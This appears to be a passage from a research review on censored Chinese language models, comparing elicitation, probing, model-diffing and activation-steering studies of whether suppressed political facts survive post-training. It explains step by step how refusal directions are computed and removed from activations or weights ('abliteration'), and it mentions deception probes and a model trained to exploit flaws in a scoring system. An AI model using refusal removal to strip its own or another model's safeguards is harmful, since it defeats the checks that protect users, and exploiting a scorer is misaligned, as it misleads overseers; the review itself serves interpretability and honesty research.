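Leaks and side effects turn up by chance, but researchers can also look for the suppressed facts by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights and checking whether the answers become more truthful. The fullest study of this kind is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues published in March 2026.

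Such work uses a modest definition of knowledge. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), a model knows a fact if it reports it under some conditions, even if it censors it most of the time. Under this definition, a model can know what happened on 4 June without holding a settled view of it.

### The questions and the scoring

Casademunt and colleagues chose 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet, Falun Gong, COVID-19 and Xi Jinping, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer 0 for a falsehood, 50 for a refusal or 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten of them to tune their techniques and tested on the other 90. A question the model always refused would average 50, so the test set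 leans towards questions it tends to answer falsely.

The facts used to check answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split those answers into single claims. A claim became a reference fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. One fact for the question of why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform. A claim therefore counts as true if several American models agree on it, which is good enough for names and dates but less so for disputed claims.

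The two main models tested were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images. Each answered every question ten times under each technique. Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals, gave every other answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and marked each reference fact as stated, omitted or contradicted.

The researchers also pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. One correct mention in ten answers is enough, as long as no other answer contradicts it.

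### How much came back

The techniques fall into four broad kinds:

- **Plain text continuation** drops the chat template and has the model continue a document.
- **Examples in context** put the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions ahead of the sensitive one.
- **Honesty training** fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant is candid about its instructions or its earlier answers, none of them about the censored topics.
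- **Activation interventions** add a direction linked to truthful statements, or remove one linked to refusal.

In the table, "false" is the share of single answers that contradict at least one reference fact.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: facts recovered | Qwen3-32B: false | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 36.6% | 26.5% | 45.4% |
| Plain text continuation | 85.1% | 16.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
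| Examples in context | 85.9% | 20.7% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 32.9% | 73.2% | 37.0% |
| Truthfulness direction added | 84.9% | 24.8% | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 23.4% | 42.5% | 57.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini, the source of the facts, recovered 97.8% of them and contradicted a fact in 3.9% of its answers, so these figures are the practical limit. None of the techniques reduced either Qwen model's rate of contradictions to 3.9%.

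The largest gain came from honesty training on the smaller model, which raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. Part of this gain could come from fewer refusals and longer answers, which mention more facts. But longer answers alone would not explain why the share of facts that the model contradicted more often than it stated also fell, from 44% to 20%.

Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals in both models but had opposite effects on false answers. Qwen3-32B gave fewer of them. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 18% to under 1%, but the share of false answers rose by 12 points, so many of the answers that replaced its refusals were evidently false. This is closer to what we would expect from strengthening than from a mask with the truth directly underneath, although the smaller model may also just know less. The modified models came from a third party that had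 trained them a little more to repair the damage, and this extra training could also have affected the results.

Post-training mostly shapes the assistant's turn, so Casademunt and colleagues also had the models write the user's side of the conversation, where censorship tied strictly to the assistant's turn should not apply. Both models gave fewer facts this way than they did by default, apparently for mundane reasons. The smaller model wrote very short user messages, and Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply to it.

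The researchers tried the two simplest techniques on three much larger models as well:

| Model | Facts recovered by default | Plain text continuation | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was set to continue plain text, only 5.6% of its answers contradicted a reference fact, compared with 37.6% by default. The lower figure is close to GPT-4.1-mini's rate. Qwen3.5-397B was more resistant, and 31% of its answers were still false after it was shown truthful examples. The experiments left out a version of R1 distilled into Llama because it gave far fewer false answers to begin with.

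### Detecting the false answers

A model that retains the facts might also recognise its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each of the two Qwen3 models its own default answers as if another model had written them, and asking whether the answers were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They left out ambiguous answers, on which the scores disagreed.

The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers a method catches and the share of truthful answers it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, against 92% for the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini, so the censored model had kept most of its ability to tell false answers from truthful ones. The smaller model scored 83%, against 96%. It caught nearly all the false answers but also flagged 29% of the truthful ones as false.

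These results show a little less than they seem to, because the models had to judge bias and evasion as well as accuracy. A model could do well by recognising official language, without knowing which facts the answer had left out or distorted.

The result also depended on whether the answer was presented as the model's own. When the researchers asked in the same conversation whether the previous answer had been inaccurate or biased, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75% and the smaller model's to 34%, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model flagged 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its false ones. As an outside judge, it rejected answers that it didn't flag as the assistant, so the restriction seems to depend partly on the assistant's role.

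*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar gap between classifying and answering. The paper tested whether four models could tell political content that might mobilise people from content that would not. Three could, as measured by agreement with the paper's own coding, but their refusals didn't follow these judgements. Qwen3.8 Max refused 38 of the 216 items it had itself labelled non-mobilising. The fourth model, Doubao, blocked even the request to classify, so its refusals don't show whether it could tell the difference.

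Probes can be used to detect false answers without asking the model whether they are false. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of identical true statements, one preceded by an instruction to give accurate information and the other by an instruction to give inaccurate information. The training data had nothing to do with Chinese politics, yet the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 71% on Qwen3-32B's answers and 83% on the smaller model's. This suggests that a model's internal state when it gives a censored answer has something in common with its state when a user has told it to say false things.

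I would be wrong to call that a truth detector, however good the second figure looks.

 

The same probes barely separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Qwen3-32B's probe had an AUROC of 0.61, and the smaller model's had 0.53. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

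In a simpler attempt, Zhuang, Reinthal and Fornasiere (*Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*) trained a deception probe on Qwen2.5-72B, but it did no better than chance on sensitive Chinese questions (AUROC 0.45). However, they compared answers to sensitive questions with answers to harmless ones, rather than false answers with true ones, and their probe read only one of the model's 80 layers. A matching probe on Llama 3.3, which has no Chinese political training, scored 0.71 on the same questions, possibly because it was reacting to grim subject matter rather than deception.

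Larger training sets seem to help a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations. In most of these, the text itself shows whether the final statement is false. They then tested the probes on six models' answers to the same 90 political questions. On all but the smallest model, every kind of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, they used only answers that a judging model had rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier, and the two groups probably differ in tone as well as truthfulness. Larger Qwen3.5 models also gave fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones, so some of the small models' errors may come from ignorance rather than censorship.

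### Were the facts there all along?

The main argument for retention is that neither the honesty training nor the examples in context covered the censored topics, so the models could not have learned from them what Charter 08 was. The honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues tested in full also used answers written by Qwen models, so it could not have passed on facts from an American model.

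The choice of questions limits how far this conclusion extends. The researchers say they preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that it always refused. If post-training had completely overridden a fact, the model would never state it, and a test set chosen this way might well leave it out. Qwen3-32B recovered 69% of the facts without any special technique, simply by answering ten times, so much of this material was not well hidden. The researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would easily get the model to answer the questions it always refused, but they did not test this.

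Results from the larger models help answer this objection. The test questions were selected using only Qwen3-32B's answers, regardless of whether DeepSeek-R1 or MiniMax-M2.5 ever got them right. Both of these models still recovered around 90% of the facts.

Guessing is a more serious problem. Asked how a jailed dissident's relatives fared after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, anyone can guess that the police watched and harassed them. In the published sample answers to that question, Qwen3-32B sometimes correctly named Liu Xiaobo's wife as Liu Xia, but other elicited answers called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie or Zhao Weigui. The judge counted eight reference facts and only one contradiction in the Zhao Weigui answer. A wrong name doesn't affect the fact count unless it conflicts with something on the list, although the same answer's honesty score was only 25 out of 100.

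The share of facts recovered probably overstates how much detail the models retained, because they may have guessed some of the facts. Guessing can't explain all of them, since some answers to the question about Liu Xiaobo include Charter 08 and the length of his prison sentence. Researchers could estimate how much guessing contributes by adding plausible but false claims to the list of facts and counting how often the models state them.

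Plain text continuation is the technique most exposed to this problem. The document that the models had to continue described the official answer as censored and called for a more objective one. It gave no facts about the topic, but it hinted at the direction of the true answer, which makes guessing easier. Examples in context gave no such hint, so DeepSeek-R1's 92% with that technique is the better evidence.

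It is less clear why the techniques work. Filling the context with random chat also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, and adding more truthful examples stopped helping after 16. The researchers suggest that a long conversation may weaken the restriction whatever it contains. This doesn't weaken the argument that the model retained the knowledge, since random chat can't teach it about Falun Gong either. If anything, it makes the restriction look shallow, because unrelated text can loosen it. But a more truthful answer isn't necessarily the result of encouraging honesty.

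Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but training on the same instructions with answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. If any further training were enough to remove the restriction, both versions should have worked. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers, which an American model wrote, may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values". They made this comparison on only the ten tuning questions, so the difference may not be reliable. If it is, some of the improvement came from moving the model towards a different kind of assistant rather than from uncovering what its earlier post-training had hidden.

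### A hidden view or another role?

The same doubt applies to elicited answers in general. In the plain text documents, the model had to write the lines of an "unbiased AI", and the researchers observe that this was very effective at getting it to behave as an unbiased persona. The larger models often continued past the answer and invented more questions, with notes on how a Chinese AI and an unbiased one would each respond. These models could write both parts, and nothing in such a text indicates that the unbiased character expresses the model's real view while the Chinese one hides it.

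Marks and colleagues give an example of how misleading elicited text can be. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words implying that it had a secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such aim. Because the prompt implied a secret goal, the model supplied a typical one from stories about AI taking over the world, where paperclips are the stock example.

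Researchers can check a model's factual claims against the historical record, but they have no outside record of its hidden opinions. If a model playing an unbiased AI gives the correct date and charge for Liu Xiaobo's arrest, it must have retained them. The objection that the model is only playing a role therefore doesn't affect most of the evidence about facts, but it removes most of what the elicited answers might have shown about the model's stance.

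The objection also applies to honesty training. The data that worked best came from *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to switch into a second, honest persona that reviews what the first one wrote. Casademunt and colleagues used that persona's reviews as the assistant's replies, so their training may have taught the Qwen models a new role as much as it removed an old restriction. But a role can still give access to real information. In one test, Dietz and colleagues used a model that its developer had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in a scoring system. With no conversation to review, the honest persona often admitted to this and listed specific tricks the model had learned.

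Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may not be lying in either place, because a prompt can change what the model believes instead of making it hide a belief. Nanda later supervised the Casademunt study, which describes the censored answers as dishonest. By Smith and colleagues' reasoning, the model might instead believe the official account while it plays the assistant and the critical account while it plays the unbiased AI.

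Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a way to decide between the two, at least in principle. One of their tests for belief is to remove whatever pushes the model towards the false answer, change as little else as possible, and see how it answers. This works when the pressure comes from a sentence in the prompt, but in a state-aligned model the pressure is in the weights and the topic triggers it, so the question has no neutral version.

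The scores are weak evidence about stance, because they measure only whether an answer contains the facts. One of Qwen3-32B's elicited answers about Liu Xiaobo's family describes surveillance and harassment, then adds that China maintains that its courts are independent and that everyone's rights are protected. The judge credited it with 11 facts. An answer like this is consistent with both masking and strengthening, since under either one the model can state the facts again and still use the official voice.

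To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask both the chat model and its base model for judgements, such as whether the crackdown was justified. Casademunt and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as their reference and did not test a base model, so they also can't tell whether post-training removed the facts that no technique recovered or the model never learned them.

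## Comparing the insides of models before and after post-training

Elicitation experiments show what a chat model can still state, but they can't show what post-training changed without the base model for comparison. One way to look for those changes is to give both models the same text and compare their activations.

A base model and its own chat version are the cleanest pair to compare, because they share most of their training and their activations are directly comparable. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so at first each position in a list of activations means the same thing in both models, and researchers can test a direction from one in the other. Models that different companies trained from scratch don't share coordinates in this way, and may not even split text into the same tokens.

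The rest of post-training is still a confounder, since general training in caution could also shift a chat model's activations on questions about Tiananmen.

### What ordinary post-training leaves in place

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) provides a baseline for how much post-training changes a model when nobody is trying to suppress a fact. Du, Li and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple statements, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Seattle is in France" (false). They ran a true statement through the model and saved its activations. Then they ran the matching false statement and replaced one activation, for one token at one layer, with the saved one. If this shifted the model towards answering "true", that position carried the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every token and layer produced a map of where the model holds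 such facts.

In Llama, the maps for the base and chat models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. These figures may overstate the similarity, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes the maps agree wherever both had low values. In a more informative test, they pasted the base model's activations into the chat model. This almost always restored the true answer, so the chat model could still use the base model's representation of the fact. Pasting the chat model's activations into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new representations while keeping the old ones usable.

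Post-training also preserved the direction that separates true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base Llama model classified statements inside the chat model about as well as a probe trained on the chat model, with gaps of less than four percentage points. The refusal direction did not transfer as well from the base model to the chat model. Llama's chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95%. Kissane and colleagues had found a closer link between base and chat refusals, but they had moved the direction from the chat model to the base model, which Du and colleagues agree works.

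So post-training kept the facts and built much of the refusal afresh, as masking predicts. But this training wasn't meant to hide facts such as where Paris is. Training that contradicts what a model has learned might do more damage to that knowledge. Du and colleagues cite one case closer to suppression, a study by Lee and colleagues of training against toxic language. The training left the vectors that promote such language in place, and the model learned to bypass them.

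### The same directions in Qwen3.5, before and after

The blogger s314 made a similar comparison on a state-aligned model, Qwen3.5-9B, using cosine similarity. This measures the angle between two directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

For a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 4), a·b is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53°. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

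Matching directions in the base and chat models had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 near the input (an angle of 22°) and about 0.5 in the middle layers (60°). The close match near the input is unsurprising, because activations there mostly reflect which words are in the prompt. Directions with a similarity of 0.5 still have a lot in common, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually score within about 0.03 of zero.

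It is harder to judge what the change consists of. Suppose the base model has a direction t for sensitive topics. The chat model might keep t intact and add a second component r, at right angles to it, that represents the official answer it is about to give. A researcher who compared sensitive and harmless questions in the chat model would then measure t + r, and its similarity to t would be

|t| / √(|t|² + |r|²)

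This equals 0.5 when r is about 1.7 times as long as t. The original signal would then be undamaged, with a larger new one added to it. But training could also have produced the same score by rotating t itself, which would have removed part of the original signal.

Probes identified sensitive topics about equally well in both models. This is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because a probe with thousands of dimensions can separate almost any two subjects, such as food and technology. A model could also recognise that a question is about 4 June without retaining what happened that day. A better test of whether the base model's representation survived post-training would be to apply the base model's probe to the chat model, as Du and colleagues did for truth.

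### Where a base model fails to imitate its chat version

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train one model to imitate another on harmless text and then look for topics where the imitation fails. They designed the method to find hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. For a base model and its chat version, it works like this:

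1. They make a trainable copy of the base model and leave the chat model fixed.
2. They run roughly 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, through both models. They adjust the copy to reduce the squared distance between the two sets of activations, Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(chat, x)‖², where x is a prompt and l a layer.
3. They run 518 groups of ten new prompts through both models and measure the remaining difference at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything. One score uses the distance between the activations and another uses the angle.
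4. They express each group's average as a number of standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts.

This removes much of the confounding from the rest of post-training. The copy learns the chat model's general habits because they show up on ordinary prompts, but it has little chance to learn a habit that appears only on rare topics.

In the test of Qwen2.5-7B, the group of politically sensitive questions about China ranked first of the 518, at 4.4 standard deviations above the harmless level by distance and 3.6 by angle. It ranked above requests for explosives and for cyberattack methods, where safety training had presumably changed the model too. When the procedure was repeated with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the China group scored below the harmless average.

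The Llama result makes it unlikely that chat training in general causes the gap, or that the topic was too rare in WildChat for the copy to learn. The control is imperfect because Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese text and may represent the subject too crudely for a gap to appear.

Separate test prompts allow comparison with behaviours the researchers planted themselves. Each cell gives the distance score, then the angle score.

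| Model | Behaviour | Prompts that should trigger it | Nearby prompts that shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Political alignment | 4.33 / 5.01 | −0.61 / −0.25 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Political alignment | 1.76 / 0.85 | 0.41 / −0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | Left-wing policy slant when the user claims a federal job | 4.81 / 6.98 | 3.00 / 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 40.44 / 204.26 | 2.98 / 3.69 |

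Haselhorst and colleagues call the political signal modest. It is weaker than any of the planted signals, though Qwen's is not far below the weakest. The more interesting result is that the political behaviour did not raise the scores of nearby prompts, while both planted behaviours in the table did. That fits a narrow mechanism that detects the topic, as masking predicts, better than an official voice that carries over into other subjects and gradually fades. How much weight this deserves depends on how close the nearby prompts were.

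The DeepSeek result is weak. The China group was in the top 5%, but neither of the two groups rated relevant to censorship reached the top ten, and the angle score was unremarkable. The paper's appendix also describes the DeepSeek model tested as a base checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the test compared a base model with its chat version.

Haselhorst and colleagues are mostly careful about intent. In one passage of their appendix, they express high confidence that Alibaba put the behaviour in deliberately, but they withdraw this in their limitations section. They point out there that comparing a base model with its chat version can't distinguish a behaviour someone installed on purpose from any other effect of post-training. The method also can't show whether the chat model has lost any facts. A large score means that the two models process a question differently, which would be true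 under overriding, masking or strengthening.

The researchers also tested how much the choice of a related starting model matters. For two altered Qwen models, they used Llama 3.1 as the starting copy and added a layer to translate between the two sets of coordinates. Scores on triggering prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4. Comparisons across developers are therefore possible but much less sensitive.

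### A feature for the government's line

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes that kind of comparison anyway. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned jointly from two models. For each token, it approximates each model's activations as a sum of dictionary entries:

h(A) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ aᵢ and h(B) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i (French text, for example) is on that token, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions that represent it in models A and B. Only about 200 of the 131,072 features are active on a typical token, which makes it easier to work out what each one stands for. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models have. To counter this, the researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's directions for those features at zero.

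They trained the crosscoder on activations from the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 million matched tokens of web text and chat. Claude then described each feature from the texts that activated it most and flagged the ones worth testing. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen. Turning the feature up made it write something like propaganda, and turning it down made it give a more truthful answer.

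The researchers varied the feature's strength on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with the party's narratives and for coherence. In Qwen, agreement rose and fell with the feature's strength, and the answers stayed coherent. The same intervention had almost no effect in Llama. Turning the feature up on questions about other countries made Qwen bring up the party unprompted, so the feature isn't a general one for propaganda.

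The broad party feature appeared in every training run, but narrower features, such as those for Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status, appeared in only some. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model had a party feature with similar effects. This is only a partial replication because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

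Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning it up in Llama changed a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, while turning it up in Qwen left the ratings at their minimum. No regulator is known to have ordered Meta to train this feature into Llama, so a feature for a patriotic voice can evidently develop without a state mandate, perhaps from the pretraining text. Qwen's party feature could have started the same way, and post-training could then have strengthened it by making it more active.

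*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes no claim about where the features came from. The researchers could have learned more by comparing Qwen3-8B with its own base model, but their early attempts to compare base models with fine-tuned versions had problems. A simpler check might be enough. Researchers could run the base model on texts that activate the party feature in the chat model and see whether its activations also move along the feature's direction. If they do, and if adding that direction to its activations makes the base model write in the official voice, the voice was there before post-training.

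### What erasure would look like

Suppose researchers gave the base and chat models true and false statements about the 1989 crackdown. If post-training had erased the facts, a probe could tell the true statements from the false ones in the base model but would do no better than chance in the chat model. Attempts to locate those facts inside the chat model would also find nothing. To rule out general damage, researchers would have to check that the probe still worked in both models on statements about cities. If post-training had only masked the facts, the probe would work on the crackdown statements in both models, even when the chat model gave the wrong answer.

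No study here has found the erasure pattern, but this gives only limited support to masking because none of them ran this test on suppressed facts. Du and colleagues used the closest method, but they tested uncontroversial facts in models with no Chinese political training.

The true and false statements in the test will need to match in style. If the false ones sound like state media and the true ones like a foreign newspaper, a probe could separate them by style rather than by truth. Statements about names, dates and prison terms would work better, because researchers could change one detail and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

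## Altering the internal signals behind censored answers

Comparing a base model with its chat version can show that their activations differ on political questions, but not whether this difference affects their answers. Activation interventions can test that. If post-training masked the facts, removing the signal behind a censored answer should bring back answers like the base model's. If post-training strengthened the official voice, the official framing should remain, and if it overrode the facts, the model should make up answers.

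### Finding a direction and removing it

Most of these experiments start with a difference of averages. Researchers record a model's activations at one layer for a set of sensitive questions and a set of harmless ones, average each set and subtract the harmless average from the sensitive one. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction v of length one. They then change each activation h as the model runs:

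h′ = h − a(h·v)v

Here h·v measures how far h extends along v, which we can call its reading, and a sets the strength of the change.

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose the sensitive questions average (4, 6) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new question about Tiananmen produces h = (5, 5), with a reading of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. At strength 1,

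h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The reading is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

At strength a, the new reading is (1 − a) times the old one. A strength of 1 removes the signal exactly. A strength of 2 turns a reading of 7 into −7, which over-corrects by pushing the activation well past the harmless questions' average of 2.2.

Even exact removal takes the reading to 0, slightly past that average. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, avoid this by measuring readings from a neutral point, the average activation for prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. When they moved activations to that point on harmful requests, the models still refused about half the time, so removing a refusal signal evidently does not reliably make a model answer. Refusals became rare only when they pushed the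 activations past that point, away from refusal.

### Why a perfect probe proves little

Before removing a direction, researchers need some reason to think that it represents political sensitivity, and a probe's accuracy alone doesn't provide one. Frank trained probes on 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched ones, and they sorted every question correctly in all nine open-weight models. But in Qwen3-8B, probes for food and technology were just as accurate, and so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

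If three points in a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate them into any two groups. Likewise, a flat boundary can almost always separate 48 points in 4,096 dimensions into any two groups. A perfect score on the training questions therefore provides no information about what the model represents.

A probe's accuracy is evidence only when it is tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Frank trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Average accuracy in eight models was between 93.8% and 100%. With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen questions fell to about 50%, as expected by chance. Some models' figures are inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. GLM-4, for example, scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged 78.8% across its middle layers.

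The probes may also have learned to detect China rather than political sensitivity, since all the sensitive questions concerned China and the matched ones did not. A probe on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no known training in Beijing's positions, scored 99.0%. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also represented the topic but refused no political questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese, so a model can evidently detect a sensitive subject without censoring its answer.

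Frank explains this as a process with three stages. In detection, the model represents the question as concerning a sensitive subject. In routing, a learned process connects what the model has detected to a way of responding. The output is the resulting refusal, official framing or factual answer. In the mixture formula, routing would set the shares wₖ(x). Frank argues that post-training mainly installs routing and leaves the knowledge in place, which is close to the masking hypothesis.

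The account is hard to test directly because Frank infers routing from its effects, when an intervention changes the answer but leaves detection intact. Frank describes the account as an explanatory framework rather than an observed mechanism. Whether it supports masking depends on what happens when researchers remove the political direction.

### Removing the political direction from four models

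Frank tried this on Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and reports that it removed the censorship and produced accurate answers in all but Qwen3-8B. A person classified 96 answers from the other three models, 32 for each of three conditions. The third condition removed a different direction, for refusing harmful requests.

| Type of answer | Unaltered | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
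|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% (15) | 53.1% (17) | 43.8% (14) |
| Partly factual | 15.6% (5) | 21.9% (7) | 34.4% (11) |
| Evasive in the party's favour | 18.8% (6) | 12.5% (4) | 15.6% (5) |
| Made up | 15.6% (5) | 12.5% (4) | 6.2% (2) |

Removing the political direction produced two more accurate answers out of 32 and two fewer evasive ones. If the answers are independent, the gain in accuracy is about half a standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The total number of accurate and partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24. But removing the safety direction raised it to 25, so there is no evidence in the table that the political direction had a distinctive effect.

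The panel was also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because it contained little censorship. Phi-4-mini is an American model, and GLM-4-9B had given mostly accurate answers even in Chinese. The DeepSeek model was the best candidate for improvement, but the table combines all three models, so its figures would mostly hide a large improvement in that model alone.

Refusals seem to provide stronger evidence, since Frank states that removing the political direction eliminated them in every model. Removing a sentiment, formality or random direction had only small effects. However, the DeepSeek model had refused only 2 of 48 questions before the removal, and Phi-4-mini only 3. Qwen3-8B had refused 23.6% of 72 questions, which leaves more room for an effect, but removing a direction computed from a broad range of Chinese political topics lowered the rate only to about 18%, or roughly four fewer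 refusals. Removing one of the unrelated directions changed the number of refusals by two.

A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone did much better on Tiananmen questions, reducing refusals from nearly 100% to zero. But Frank had also used half of the test questions to choose the strength of the intervention. Frank then repeated the test with separate questions, but the unaltered model refused none of them, so the intervention had no refusals to remove. At two of the six layers tested, the altered model refused one question. Frank nevertheless concluded that the repeated test had resolved the problem of reused questions.

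Frank also concludes that each developer's training builds its own routing, partly because Qwen3-8B's political direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.004 with GLM-4's and did not reduce GLM-4's refusals. But models trained from scratch don't share coordinates, so we would expect these results even if both models used the same mechanism.

Comparisons within a model are more meaningful, though they depend heavily on the prompts. In four of the five models compared, the political and safety directions were almost at right angles. In GLM-4, their similarity at an early layer was 0.93 when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts, but 0.16 with a broader set. In Yi, the similarity was 0.83 when estimated from eight pairs of safety prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. A direction that changes this much with the prompts can't be treated as a fixed part of the model.

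### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B behaved differently when Frank removed the political direction. It stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, or Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% described the right event but gave the wrong date, and only about 1% were accurate.

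Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but the two figures in the table add up to 59%. Another 14% were generic filler that had lost the topic, which would bring the total to about 73%, so the 72% probably includes the filler. A further 19% were incoherent. The answers came from interventions of very different strengths, so none of these percentages describes how the model behaves under any one intervention.

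Frank takes the wrong events as a sign of entanglement, meaning that the facts and the restriction share the same direction, so that removing one damages the other. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the model represents what happened at Tiananmen along a second direction f, and the cosine similarity between f and v is c. After the intervention, the share of the factual signal that remains along f is

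1 − ac²

If the two directions are at right angles, their similarity c is 0 and the facts are unharmed. If c is 0.6, removal at strength 1 leaves 64% of the signal, strength 2 leaves 28%, and strength 3 makes it slightly negative. At strength 10, a similarity of 0.32 is enough to wipe out the signal.

Frank tried only strengths above 1 on Qwen3-8B. A modest overlap between the facts and the restriction could therefore have caused severe damage, even if exact removal would have left most of the facts intact. But strength can't be the whole explanation for answers that described the wrong event. When Frank removed the safety direction from the same model, none of the 48 answers did this, although 35% were still refusals and none was fully accurate. Something about the political direction made the model confuse one event with another.

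The way researchers compute the direction may be responsible. If the sensitive questions are about Tiananmen and the matched ones are about events elsewhere, the difference between their averages includes everything that distinguishes Tiananmen from those events. Part of that difference may be a signal to refuse, but part must identify the place, the country and the year. Subtracting the whole difference could make a question about Tiananmen look like a question about a well-known event somewhere else, which fits the answers about Pearl Harbor. The entanglement would then be in the computed direction and not necessarily in the model.

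The crosscoder study provides independent evidence that Qwen3-8B retains at least some of these facts. Turning down the model's feature for the party line made its answer about Tiananmen more truthful. That feature may have represented the official voice more cleanly than a difference between two small sets of questions, because the crosscoder learned it from varied text. If a better-aimed intervention can still recover the facts, the wrong events don't show that post-training overrode them.

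A simple control would be to remove the same direction from Qwen3-8B's base model. If the base model also started describing Pearl Harbor, the intervention would be destroying knowledge of the topic regardless of political training.

### Refusals disappear but the official position remains

Some people edit a model's weights so that the refusal direction stays out of its activations permanently. Hobbyists call this "abliteration" and share the results as uncensored models. In one version, they replace each matrix W that writes to the model's activations with

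W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

For any input x, the matrix now outputs Wx − (v·Wx)v, which is the earlier formula at strength 1. The direction v usually comes from harmful and harmless requests, not political ones.

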